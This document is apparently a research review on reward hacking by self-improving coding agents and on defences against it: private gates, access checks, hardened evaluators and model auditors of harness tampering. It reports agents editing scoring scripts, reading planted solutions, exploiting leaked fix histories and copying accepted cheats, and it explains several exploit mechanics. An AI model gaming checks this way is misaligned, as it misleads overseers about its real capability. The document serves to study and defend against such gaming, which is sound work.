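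In a driving simulation with eight candidates and four tests per decision, the average loss from choosing wrongly was 0.0055 with PIVOT-KG and 0.0435 when the four tests went to randomly chosen candidates. Some of this difference may come from PIVOT-KG's learned correction rather than its choice of tests. PIVOT-KG also clearly helped in Leduc poker but made almost no difference in Kuhn poker. The main Melting Pot comparison was inconclusive, and in one secondary condition there PIVOT-KG did worse than random testing. All of this evidence comes from simulations, and we don't yet know how often deployment reverses the ranking of changes to a coding agent's harness.

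### Rejected cheats that other agents can still copy

Rejecting a cheat with a hidden test does not stop later proposers from copying it if they can still read it. In AIDE², for example, the outer-loop agent can read every earlier version and its grade.

In Vaid's experiments with agent teams, about a third of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. The agents worked on problems from ImpossibleBench, each with a faulty test that an honest solution would fail. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so better reviewing would hardly have helped. In a different experiment, agents with the same model cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

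Agents may copy an accepted cheat because they infer that the system permits cheating, and they may copy any cheat in the record because it shows them a method that passes the test. Vaid's experiments support both explanations. When the record labelled a cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. This fell to 68% with one added line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheating agent had received a penalty, so the label mattered, but most agents still used the method.

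The effect depends on the model and on what the next agent inherits. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The tendency to cheat again on a new problem largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes. The rate was then 39%, compared with 32% for agents whose predecessors had seen an empty record.

Vaid recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. A private gate does this and should reduce the number of cheats labeled as accepted. Removing rejected cheats from the record might help further, but nobody has tested that. Someone would also have to identify the cheats, because hiding every rejected candidate would also remove the record of honest failures.

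### The case for an evaluator that changes

SEAL and AIDE² both rely on a fixed test. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) argue in *who evaluates the evaluator* that such a test eventually limits progress. The loop defines improvement as a higher score, so once an agent does everything the test rewards, the loop can't select for anything better. In their long searches with a fixed evaluator, progress stalled because the strong candidates all scored about the same. Some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, have no objective test.

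In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe an alternative search method in which AI evaluators evolve alongside the agents they judge. The method's name comes from a hypothesis in evolutionary biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do too.

1. The system freezes the current evaluator for a period called an epoch and uses it to score every agent.
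2. During the epoch, the search also produces rival evaluators. The system tests them on an anchor, a hidden set of examples with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the epoch, a rival takes over only if it beats the current evaluator on the anchor. Ties go to the current evaluator.
4. If the evaluator changes, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one.

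The comparison in step 3 uses a cautious estimate of accuracy, the 5th percentile of a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + F, where S and F count right and wrong answers. The estimate is about 0.53 for an evaluator that gets 8 of 10 examples right and about 0.73 for one that gets 80 of 100 right, which makes it harder to win the comparison through a short lucky streak. Deleting the old scores also matters, because in a control run that kept them, a new evaluator barely changed the ranking of the agents.

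The best evidence for the ceiling comes from a paper-writing experiment. When the AI reviewer was fixed, it accepted all 75 test papers from the final writer, so it could no longer help to improve the writer. That reviewer agreed with human decisions on only 78% of the anchor papers, compared with 52 of 57 (91%) for the reviewer in a run that allowed reviewers to be replaced. This is a strong argument against keeping one fallible AI judge for a long search, but a weaker one against a large set of hidden cases with correct answers, because an agent can pass those only by getting them right if nothing leaks.

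The gains on tasks with objective tests are small. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the Red Queen system's best coding agent passed 82.1% of the 28 held-out tasks, two more tasks than the best agent from a search with a fixed evaluator, which passed 75.0%. On Polyglot, the Red Queen agent passed 71.7% of 166 tasks and the fixed-evaluator agent passed 69.9%, a difference of three tasks. In paper writing, the average acceptance rate rose from 21.8% to 40.5%, but the judges were four AI reviewers, one of which had evolved in the same system. No person assessed whether the papers were better.

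The DeepSWE run also shows that a poor evaluator can be promoted. Besides the benchmark's own tests, the system used an evolving AI reviewer to judge code changes. Iacob and colleagues checked its verdicts against the test results. The first six reviewers to take over had all been promoted on the anchor, yet each accepted between 82% and 100% of the code changes that failed the tests, and they gave the search almost no information. The last reviewer accepted only 21% of failing changes, but also only 35% of passing ones. It took over after the search had produced its winning coding agent, so better judgement by the reviewer can't explain much of that agent's lead. Shared code may explain more, as 83% of the accepted changes to code affected parts that the coder and the reviewer both used.

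So the Red Queen system still relies on a fixed hidden test, now to evaluate the evaluators. Iacob and colleagues consider this anchor necessary because without it the evaluators could drift until a high score meant nothing. They also acknowledge that it limits the evaluators to what the anchor can measure, and that their runs were too short to show whether the benefits keep growing. Because the system uses the same anchor at every checkpoint, the anchor can become less reliable over time, like any reused holdout.

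Their first attempt to go beyond the anchor was to reward new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search had a known bias toward AI-written papers, which it accepted at up to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. The new reviewer accepted both at similar rates, but it agreed with human decisions 80% of the time, compared with 88% for the biased reviewer. The reward also applied to rejecting AI-written papers that deserved acceptance.

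## Experiments that record or block access to the evaluator

A private gate protects a self-improvement loop only while the agent cannot read the hidden cases or change the code that scores them. Hidden tests and score alarms can reveal a breach only if it produces unusual scores. An access check examines which files the agent opened or changed.

### What an access check inspects

The check uses four kinds of evidence: the files a change edits, the files the agent reads at run time, fingerprints of the scoring code and answers, and a second score computed outside the agent's workspace. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character of the file changes.

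1. Before the run, list every file that affects the score, including answer keys, settings and stored results. Record each file's fingerprint and keep a clean copy where the agent cannot reach it.
2. Run the candidate in a fresh workspace, block reads of the hidden cases, and log every file that it reads or writes.
3. Compare the candidate's edits and the current fingerprints with the list.
4. Copy only the candidate's expected output, such as a trained model, to a separate environment, and score it there with the clean copies.
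5. Label a changed scoring file as possible tampering and a read of the hidden cases as possible leakage. If the two scores differ but neither has happened, label the result inconclusive, since noise can also cause a difference.
6. Give the gate the recomputed score, and send flagged changes to an auditor. If the candidate read hidden cases, rerun it without that access first.

For example, suppose the incumbent gets 800 of 1,000 hidden cases right. A proposer rewrites how the agent prepares its data, and also edits the scoring script to skip any answer with an invalid format. The new candidate gets 810 cases right and gives 80 invalid answers, so the edited script reports 810/920, or 88.0%. In step 3, the script's fingerprint no longer matches. The log contains no reads of the answers, so leakage is unlikely. In step 4, the clean script gives 81.0%. Seven points of the reported eight-point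 gain came from the edited script, and the remaining point could easily be chance. The gate works the same way whether the proposer meant the edit as a trick or a cleanup.

### RewardHackingAgents

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested which of these protections stop which attacks. The agents worked on three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of sentences. Each run started in a fresh workspace containing the data, a training script and an evaluation script, and the agent could submit edits to any of these files. The system recorded every edit, fingerprinted the evaluation script, and logged each file access with the script responsible and the type of data involved.

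The experiments checked for evaluator tampering and for train/test leakage, in which the agent reads test data or its answers during training. A scripted attacker attempted both in every run, with 120 runs per setting for each of two language models. The results were the same for both models.

| Setting | Tampering succeeded | Leakage succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing protected | 100% | 100% |
| Scoring locked | 0% | 100% |
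| Test data blocked during training | 100% | 0% |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% |

With scoring locked, the agent could still edit the script, but the system ignored the edited version and calculated the score with a clean external copy. This cannot stop leakage, because a model that has memorized the test answers gets those cases right, and an unedited script correctly reports its high accuracy. Blocking access to the test data keeps the model from learning those answers, but the agent can still edit the script to report any score.

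The protections worked against known attacks in the scripted tests, but those tests did not measure how often agents attack on their own. To find out, Atinafu and Cohen ran two ordinary agent designs with a prompt that asked them to improve the score and did not mention cheating. The agents tried to tamper with the evaluator in half of the runs, and the log recorded no leakage attempts. Locking the scoring reduced successful tampering from 50% to zero.

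The 50% figure may not apply to other agents. Any patch to the evaluation script counted as an attempt, whatever its purpose. The rate was exactly half for both models, so one of the two designs may have edited the script every time and the other never. The models, TinyLlama and an early 7-billion-parameter Qwen, are far weaker than current agents. The log worked only inside the main process, so it could have missed reads by other programs the agent launched.

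The checks raised no false alarms in 960 control runs, but the control agent made no edits, so this is weak evidence about how often the checks would flag honest agents that make edits. When nothing was protected, the two scores disagreed in 11 of 240 control runs, and Atinafu and Cohen labelled those 11 runs inconclusive.

Full protection added about 2% to the median running time of the control agent. For the ordinary agents, locking the scoring added 25% to 31%, mostly because they evaluated their work more often and each evaluation triggered extra checks. Blocking test data added a few percent. A 31% overhead would add about four days to a two-week search like the DGM's.

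### Moving the evaluator out of the workspace

Some self-improving systems keep the evaluator entirely outside the agent's workspace. *MELD* (2026) describes one such system, a team of agents for scientific research. The system also restores the protected scoring files before every validation.

Separation still leaves gaps. *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes several in a system that searches for better solutions to technical problems. If a candidate's code runs in the same process as the scoring code, it can change the scoring functions in memory without changing any file's fingerprint. Private information also leaked through the feedback channel. The system returned whatever a candidate printed during scoring, and the evaluator replayed the same workloads in the same order each time.

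An access check also cannot find mistakes in the evaluator's rules. On a signal-processing task in *AgentDiscover*, the evaluator never checked the length of the output, so a candidate that returned only two samples scored 0.9259 without solving the task. The candidate could get this score without reading or editing anything improper, and a clean copy of the evaluator would have given it the same score.

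### Closing a channel and rerunning the agent

Blocking a source of answers and rerunning the agent measures how much the score depended on that source. Two groups did this with SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 public tasks based on bugs that software projects have already fixed. The fixes are on the internet, and some copies of the benchmark also contained them in the projects' version histories.

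In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, closed both channels. Its stricter setup replaced each project's history with a single starting version and blocked the internet except for approved software-package sites. With this setup, the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell 20.7 points, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting fell 14.1 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

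The same restrictions lowered Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, by 9.1 points at the highest effort setting and by 3.8 to 8.2 points at the four lower settings. Scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 fell by 1.1 to 3.8 points. Some of these drops may come from blocking legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation. Jain also notes that the size of the drops depends on the prompt, and that agents tried to hack more often when told to keep working without stopping.

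In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon Web Services (2026) isolated the effect of version history. They tested agents without internet access, both with and without the history from after each task's starting point. Removing that history lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.45% to 50.58%, Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 3.66 points and GPT-5.4's by 3.32 points. Most of the other commercial models changed by less than a point, which is within ordinary variation between runs.

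Opus 4.6 lost 6.87 points in Amazon's experiment but less than one in Cursor's, even though Cursor closed an additional channel. The two groups used different harnesses and settings, so a model's result in one setup is a poor predictor of how much the model depends on leaked answers in another.

Another test by Gupta and colleagues is especially relevant to self-improving agents because it changed only the harness. They added a few lines to the system prompt telling the agent to inspect a project's history before editing files. With the future history available, this raised Qwen3.6 27B's score from 51.4% to 66.8%, and an improvement loop would almost certainly have kept the change. With the original prompt and no future history, the model scored 49.7%. The researchers did not report a score for the new prompt without the future history, so some of the gain could come from legitimate use of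 older history.

Blocking access to the evaluator need not make tasks harder for honest agents. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step data and programming tasks that offered shortcuts, such as a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader. Simple protections, including hiding such files from the agent, lowered the share of runs with an exploit from about 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success.

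### Hack-verifiable environments

Logs of ordinary runs can be hard to interpret because nobody knows in advance which files contain a useful shortcut. A hack-verifiable environment solves this by planting a known loophole and recording every use of it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) did this in 21 text games. It gave each agent a simulated file system containing the solution, source code with an exploitable bug, or the opponent's private instructions, depending on the game.

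Average hacking rates across four kinds of loophole ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A low rate for one loophole did not mean a low rate for the others. For example, GPT-5.4 never opened a planted solution but exploited a bug in 28% of trials. Models generally hacked more on harder games, and explicit bans reduced hacking without eliminating it. In a test of repeated games with persistent memory, three models almost always hacked again after doing so once.

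In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the method to 89 command-line tasks. They placed each task's solution and tests in a directory inside the agent's workspace, and the operating system recorded any attempt to read or write those files. Each agent ran with no warning or with one of four warnings. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

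| Model | No warning | "Avoid any loophole" | "Avoid any information leak" | "Don't open solutions or tests" | "Don't read this directory" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

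Specific warnings worked much better than general ones, but a developer can give them only for loopholes that someone has already found. The general warning in the second column is therefore the most realistic case, and access rates under it were still between 12% and 60%.

Roth and colleagues note that these rates are a lower bound on hacking, because the system cannot detect exploits that don't involve the planted files. They also ran four of the models on ImpossibleBench, where the models cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks, and on EvilGenie, where they cheated on at most 2%. Of the four, GLM-5.2 accessed the planted files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench, so the tendency to open answer files appears to be separate from the tendency to write code just to pass the tests.

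A developer could plant similar files in a loop's workspaces. If the files contained recognizable wrong answers, the developer could also tell from the candidate's output whether the candidate had used what it read.

### Repairing the evaluator before use

Access checks protect against known weaknesses, but an evaluator usually has others. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find and repair them automatically with three agents. A hacker tries to pass the evaluation without doing the task, a fixer changes the evaluator to block the exploit, and a solver attempts the task honestly to confirm that the task is still possible. They repeat this until the hacker fails or the budget runs out. The hacker can read the scoring code, which helps a weaker model find flaws that a stronger one might find without the code.

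The researchers ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash and then tested the repaired evaluators against stronger models. On KernelBench, the attack success rate fell from 76% to 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61% to 0% for Claude Opus 4.7. But the repaired evaluator also rejected every honest solution. To save time, the researchers had replaced the solver with a single reference solution. It did not use the standard method for submitting custom kernels, so nobody noticed when the fixer blocked that method. After the researchers relaxed two of the defences, the evaluator accepted 98% of Gemini's honest attempts and still blocked every attack. On 77 Terminal Bench tasks, where the loop did use a solver agent, the attack success rate fell from 39.2% to 16.7%, and the honest pass rate fell from 76.1% to 65.2%.

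Zeng and colleagues later improved this method. They first moved scoring to a separate environment that receives only the expected output files. Each repair then had to pass a review, accept a collection of known honest solutions, and allow a new agent to solve the task without help. The repair loop used GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model. The table gives results on 102 Terminal Bench tasks for Claude Opus 5, a stronger model that was not used in the repairs.

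| Share of attempts that succeeded | Original | After separation | After 15 rounds of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solutions | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attacks without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks using published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks by an agent that can read the scoring code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

These success rates come from agents told to cheat, so ordinary agents would probably hack less often. Separation gave most of the protection against published exploits, but it barely helped once the attacker could read the scoring code. Attackers with that access still succeeded in most attempts after the repairs. This is a good reason to hide the scoring code, as well as the answers, from a self-improving agent.

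The extra checks on repairs kept most honest solutions working. Without them, only 71.2% of honest attempts passed. Attacking again after each repair also helped, because each repair exposed new weaknesses. When the fixer instead saw up to 15 successful attacks and then made a single repair, which had to pass the same checks, attackers who could read the scoring code still succeeded 83.3% of the time.

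An evaluator repaired before a run may also become vulnerable as the agent changes. According to *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026), some exploits appear only after dozens of training updates, so an initial search misses them. Repairing the coding environments during training reduced the cumulative hacking rate from 36.9% to 0.06%. That experiment trained the model itself, but a harness-rewriting loop could also repair its evaluator during a run, as long as it then re-scored the incumbent.

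### When access is legitimate

The main objection to these checks is that an agent can access the evaluator without misusing it. Programmers often read tests to learn what a program should do, and some scoring scripts need fixing, like the one AIDE² repaired. EvilGenie's file-edit detector flagged agents that had already solved their problem correctly. When Thaman reviewed 50 flagged runs by hand, three were false alarms in which the agent had listed a directory's contents but never used them.

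The planted files have a similar problem. Roth and colleagues say a note in the directory indicates that agents should not explore it, but the note only explains what the files are for, so an agent that opened them in the runs without a warning broke no stated rule. Among agents that received the general warning and opened the files, half first opened them within the first quarter of the run, which could reflect ordinary exploration. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read a test file containing the full solution, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without it.

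Opus 5's disclosure is relevant to its honesty, but its score still does not measure whether it could solve the task alone. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a similar case in which Claude Opus 4.8 found a project's public fix and copied the corrected files. The model broke no explicit rule, but its score measured the ability to find an answer. A gate must check whether a score measures the intended ability, which is often possible without determining whether the agent misbehaved.

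Which kinds of access are legitimate depends on the task. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that a complete ban on internet access is wrong where looking things up is part of the job, and that each benchmark should declare what agents may use. Bans can also be broader than necessary. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes an evaluation that disables two common commands for viewing a project's history and, where it can't, marks successful runs that used either one as failures. This also penalizes agents that consult old changes for ordinary reasons. Gupta and colleagues removed only the future history, which takes away the answers but lets agents use the rest.

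When a change includes a proposed fix to the scoring script, a developer can review the fix separately from the rest of the change. If the fix is sound, the developer can use the corrected script to score both the incumbent and the candidate.

If an agent has read an answer, rerunning it without access is usually better than automatically rejecting its result. At Cursor, an AI auditor judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful SWE-bench Pro runs. Rejecting all of those runs would have lowered the model's score from 87.1% to about 32%. It still scored 73.0% without access to the history or the internet, which suggests it could solve about three quarters of the tasks whose answers it had looked up.

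## Tests of auditors that read the proposed change

An access log can show that a candidate edited the scoring script, but somebody still has to read the edit to tell whether it is a repair or a hack. A long run can produce more code than most developers want to read, so researchers have tested whether language models can read it instead. In the most direct test, Wang and colleagues audited the DGM's released runs. They study "harness tampering", which covers changes that make a version look better without making it more capable, as well as changes that break a rule the harness should follow, such as a limit on which files it may read.

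### Where a change acts and what it breaks

The auditor assesses two things about a suspicious edit. One is where in the improvement loop it acts, for which Wang and colleagues distinguish five roles.

- Execution is loading, configuring and running a version.
- Evaluation is turning the version's output into a score or judgement.
- Selection is deciding which versions to keep, reject or promote.
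- Recording is storing versions, results and decisions.
- Propagation is passing code, records or memory to later iterations.

The other question is which of seven obligations the edit breaks. The table explains each with a simple example.

| Obligation | What must hold | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it | Scoring a program by whether it compiles |
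| Representational fidelity | A record matches what it describes | Saving an accuracy of 1.0 whatever the real result |
| Procedural integrity | A calculation or decision follows its set procedure | Retrying failed tasks when the rules allow one attempt |
| Authorization and access boundaries | Actions stay within permitted limits | Reading the hidden answers |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | Protected files and data keep their required contents | Weakening a test that guards the harness |
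| Provenance and source attribution | Each item is linked to the version and run that produced it | Filing an old version's score under a new version's name |
| Required-set completeness | Everything required is present when a result is judged | Dropping crashed tasks before taking the average |

For example, one edit overwrites the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the harness saves it. Its role is recording, because the harness had already calculated the real score. The obligation it violates is representational fidelity, because the saved number no longer matches the result. If the edit had changed the calculation itself, its role would have been evaluation.

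Some hacks fit more than one label. The DGM's removed markers, for instance, could count as a breach of measurement validity or of a protected artifact. Neither label depends on what the model intended or on whether the score went up. An auditor can therefore assign both from the code alone, but a breach does not necessarily produce a false gain.

### A benchmark of planted edits

Real harness changes have no reliable labels, so Wang and colleagues planted edits in them. They used recorded changes from the DGM, from AFlow, which searches for better workflows of model calls, and from HyperAgents, which extends the DGM to also rewrite how it proposes changes. GPT-5.6 Sol added one to five pairs of edits to each change. Each pair has a tampered edit and a benign one, in the same place and with the same apparent purpose. For example, both edits might handle crashed tasks, but the tampered one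 leaves them out of the average while the benign one counts them as failures.

In the classification test (1,765 samples), the auditor saw the whole change, the original code and the lines in question, and judged whether those lines amounted to tampering. In the localization test (1,801 samples), it had to find the tampered lines itself.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote both halves of each pair, so its style can't reveal which half was tampered with. The pairing seems to work, since fastText, a simple word-based classifier trained on 1,500 similar samples, was right only 56.2% of the time. But Sol was also one of the auditors, and it may have an advantage in judging samples based on its own idea of tampering. Writing the hacks doesn't always help, however. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), GLM-5.2 inserted hacks into records of AI research runs, then came last of eight models at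 finding the hacks in the paper's benchmark.

### Judging an edit is easier than finding it

The table gives the results for the eight models that worked from a prompt alone. The column for ten benign edits is calculated from the false-flag rate, assuming the auditor's errors are independent.

| Auditor | Correct when shown the edit | Tampered edits found | Benign edits flagged | Chance of a false flag in ten benign edits | Cost of the localization test |
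|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | 63% | $168.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | 48% | $7.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.1% | 79.0% | 6.2% | 47% | $93.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | 62% | $244.00 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | 59.8% | 3.2% | 28% | $120.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 7.4% | 54% | $68.60 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | 2% | $14.70 |
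| Qwen 3.5 9B | 53.7% | 48.2% | 35.2% | 99% | $3.60 |

Most of the models were good at judging an edit once someone had pointed it out, but finding the edit themselves was harder. The two models that found the most, Sol and Opus 5, also wrongly flagged about 9% of the benign edits.

Luna's false-flag rate of 6.3% applies to each edit, and a harness change can contain many. For a change with ten benign edits, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.937¹⁰, or 48%. Suppose a loop produces 100 changes with ten benign edits each, and ten of those changes also contain one tampered edit. Luna would find seven or eight of the ten tampered edits and raise about 63 false flags. Gemini 3.7 Flash would find two or three and raise about two false flags. An auditor that rarely raises false flags, like Gemini, is therefore better suited to automatic rejection, while a person would need to check Luna's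 flags.

These rates may overstate the rates for ordinary code, because the planted benign edits were designed to resemble tampering. The test also doesn't count flags on the rest of the change, which has no verified labels.

The auditors differed much more in price than in accuracy. In the localization test, Luna cost less than half a cent per sample and Sol about 14 cents. At those prices, auditing 80 changes would cost about 35 cents with Luna and $11 with Sol. For most loops, the time people spend checking false flags will probably matter more than either cost.

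Training a small model on the planted edits did not produce a usable auditor. It raised Qwen's F1 score for classification from 43.8 to 69.6, but accuracy stayed at about 53%. The final F1 score and accuracy together imply that the trained model labeled almost every sample as tampering and correctly cleared fewer than 1% of all samples. In the localization test, it found 83.4% of the tampered edits but also flagged 81.2% of the benign ones.

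The auditors were also poor at explaining what was wrong. Even Opus 5 gave the right role for only 53.3% of the tampered edits in the localization test and the right obligation for 55.2%, counting the edits it missed as errors. Some of the errors may come from overlapping categories, but a person who relies on the auditor's explanation will often be misled about the nature of a real problem.

Finding a hack in the log of a long run is harder still. Model judges did well on EvilGenie's short contest solutions, but the typical run in Li and colleagues' HackBench benchmark is over a million characters long and contains 264 commands, often including only one hack. Opus 5 did best, finding 72.6% of the hacking commands in an average run, and 69.7% of the commands it flagged were hacks. Sol found 68.6%, but only 54.8% of the commands it flagged were hacks. Every run in HackBench contains a hack,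 so these figures don't measure how often the models would flag commands in a run without one.

### Noticing a hack and excusing it

An auditor can understand what an agent did and still fail to call it a hack. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane tested this with agents that had to process a fixed set of orders. Each agent's score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete, and it could edit the list. In one exploit, an agent added extra orders and completed them, which raised its score without any progress on the required orders.

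In 5 scripted runs and then 25 new ones, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite usually described this correctly but never called it manipulation. It made the same mistake when the prompt defined manipulation as anything that raises the score without real progress. Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model, flagged all 25 new runs and none of 25 similar-looking honest runs, but its explanations described things the agent had not done. A reviewer who checked those explanations against the log might well have dismissed the flags.

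For exploits that Kezendirane already knew about, a mechanical check with two rules did better than any model. On 60 runs by a real agent, it caught all 14 exploit attempts and flagged one of 35 honest failures. Gemini caught 9 of the 14 in the main comparison, also with one false alarm. A model is therefore most useful for exploits that no rule covers, but Gemini missed one of these, the extra-orders exploit, every time.

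Other judges have excused hacks because of what the user or the agent said. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian report in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* that judges often cleared a coding session because the user had accepted the result. They also cleared sessions in which the agent had been open about a poor solution, although neither the user's acceptance nor the agent's openness shows that the score was earned.

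### Comparing several runs

Deshpande and colleagues also tested whether judges detect hacks better when they can compare sessions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions, and three software engineers reviewed them. Of the 517 that passed review, 268 contained hacks, drawn from a list of 54 types that the judges did not see. The judges read the sessions one at a time or in groups of five or ten.

GPT-5.2, the best judge, had an F1 score of 45% when it read one session at a time and 63% when it could compare sessions. The paper's introduction instead describes the 63% as the share of hacks detected. If the F1 score averages the results for hacked and honest sessions, as the paper's definition suggests, random guessing would score about 50%, which is better than GPT-5.2 did on single sessions.

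Opus 4.5 was too cautious when judging single sessions. Everything it flagged was a hack, but it missed most of the other hacks. It also gained the most from comparing sessions, improving by 34 points with groups of ten. Across models, going from one session to five helped much more than going from five to ten. Judges also identified the type of hack more accurately when 90% of the sessions in a group were honest than when 25% were.

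An auditor in an improvement loop could compare each candidate with others from the same parent. Deshpande and colleagues did not test this on harness changes, where it might work less well. If the parent already contains a hack, all its children may inherit it, and the comparison would make the hack look normal.

Adding a second auditor may not help much either. The three best models in this test agreed with one another 90.9% of the time, about as often as one model agreed with itself on a second run (90.1%). Given their modest scores, they must share many of their mistakes, so clearance of a change by two models is weaker evidence than clearance by two independent checks.

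### The audit of five systems

Wang and colleagues then used Luna to audit the published runs of five systems. Besides the three already described, they included ADAS, which searches for new agent designs written as code, and ScientistOne, a research system that edits its workspace but does not rewrite its harness. The last column of the table shows the calculated number of benign edits per change that would produce the reported rate through false flags alone, if Luna wrongly flagged each edit independently with a probability of 6.3%.

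| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Findings still present in the final best agent | Benign edits per change that would give this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | No lineage available | 29 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 | 20 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 | 15 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 | 5 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 | 3 |

False flags could account for almost all of AFlow's rate if each change contained three benign edits. They are a less likely explanation for the higher rates, but still a possible one, because real changes often contain many edits across several files. Part of the difference between systems may reflect how much code they change at a time. However, Luna missed a quarter of the planted tampering, which would make the measured rates too low. It may also flag ordinary edits less often than the planted benign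 ones, which would mean fewer false flags. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of Luna's findings by hand, but they don't report in the main text of their paper how many were correct.

In HyperAgents and the DGM, some early findings lasted to the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations. But descendants inherit harmless edits as easily as hacks, so Luna's false flags persist too. These numbers also aren't evidence that selection favoured tampering, since three changes with the DGM's average number of findings per change would give its best agent 3.5 findings. A better test would compare how often findings occur in the winning lineage and in the discarded ones.

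The research agents in AIDE² seem to show the opposite trend, since Srikanth and colleagues found that later versions hacked less on kernel tasks. The two results are compatible because one counts breaches in an agent's code and the other measures the agent's behavior on new tasks.

### Breaches that need not raise the score

Many of Luna's findings may concern changes that had no effect on the official score. In HyperAgents, 59% of the 425 findings concerned evaluation. But *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agents in the main experiments could not edit the evaluator, the task data or the rule for choosing parents. Unless the agents got around that limit, they changed only their own evaluation code.

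One such piece of code was a performance tracker that an agent wrote to compare its versions over time. If the agent doesn't specify a type of task, the tracker calculates a single trend from all the agent's scores, including those for reviewing papers and for designing robot rewards. It could then report progress when only the mix of tasks had changed. An auditor could reasonably call this a breach of measurement validity. The flaw might lead the agent to build on the wrong version, but it would not directly raise the official score.

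HyperAgents also improved on tasks not used in the search. Its median score for designing robot rewards rose from 0.060 to 0.372. An auditor can therefore report frequent findings on a system that is really improving.

The record of a run may not show whether a hack worked, even when the attempt is obvious. *BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 agent runs and found reward hacking in 314, but the ordinary records almost never showed whether an attempt had affected the reward. Recomputing the score with a clean evaluator can often show this, and the auditor can then concentrate on explaining any difference between the two scores.

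### Barring flagged candidates from becoming parents

A loop can also act on the auditor's judgement automatically. In Vesper, the algorithm-search system presented in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026), a second agent reads each candidate's code after scoring and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Candidates flagged as exploits cannot become parents of later candidates.

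Vesper was tested on a geometry problem: fitting 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. Each setting had two runs of 40 million tokens. In some settings, the agents could also search a database of earlier attempts.

| Model proposing candidates | Database of earlier attempts | Candidates flagged | Best valid score with inspection | Best valid score without inspection |
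|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Without inspection, GPT-5.2-Codex recorded scores above 10 billion, which are impossible because the circles' total area cannot exceed 1, limiting the sum of their radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. Ishibashi and colleagues discarded scores above 3 before reporting the best valid result. With those scores removed, inspection did not improve the best score in any setting, although they claim that it helped the stronger model. Inspection also used part of the token budget, so GPT-5.2-Codex produced about a quarter fewer candidates.

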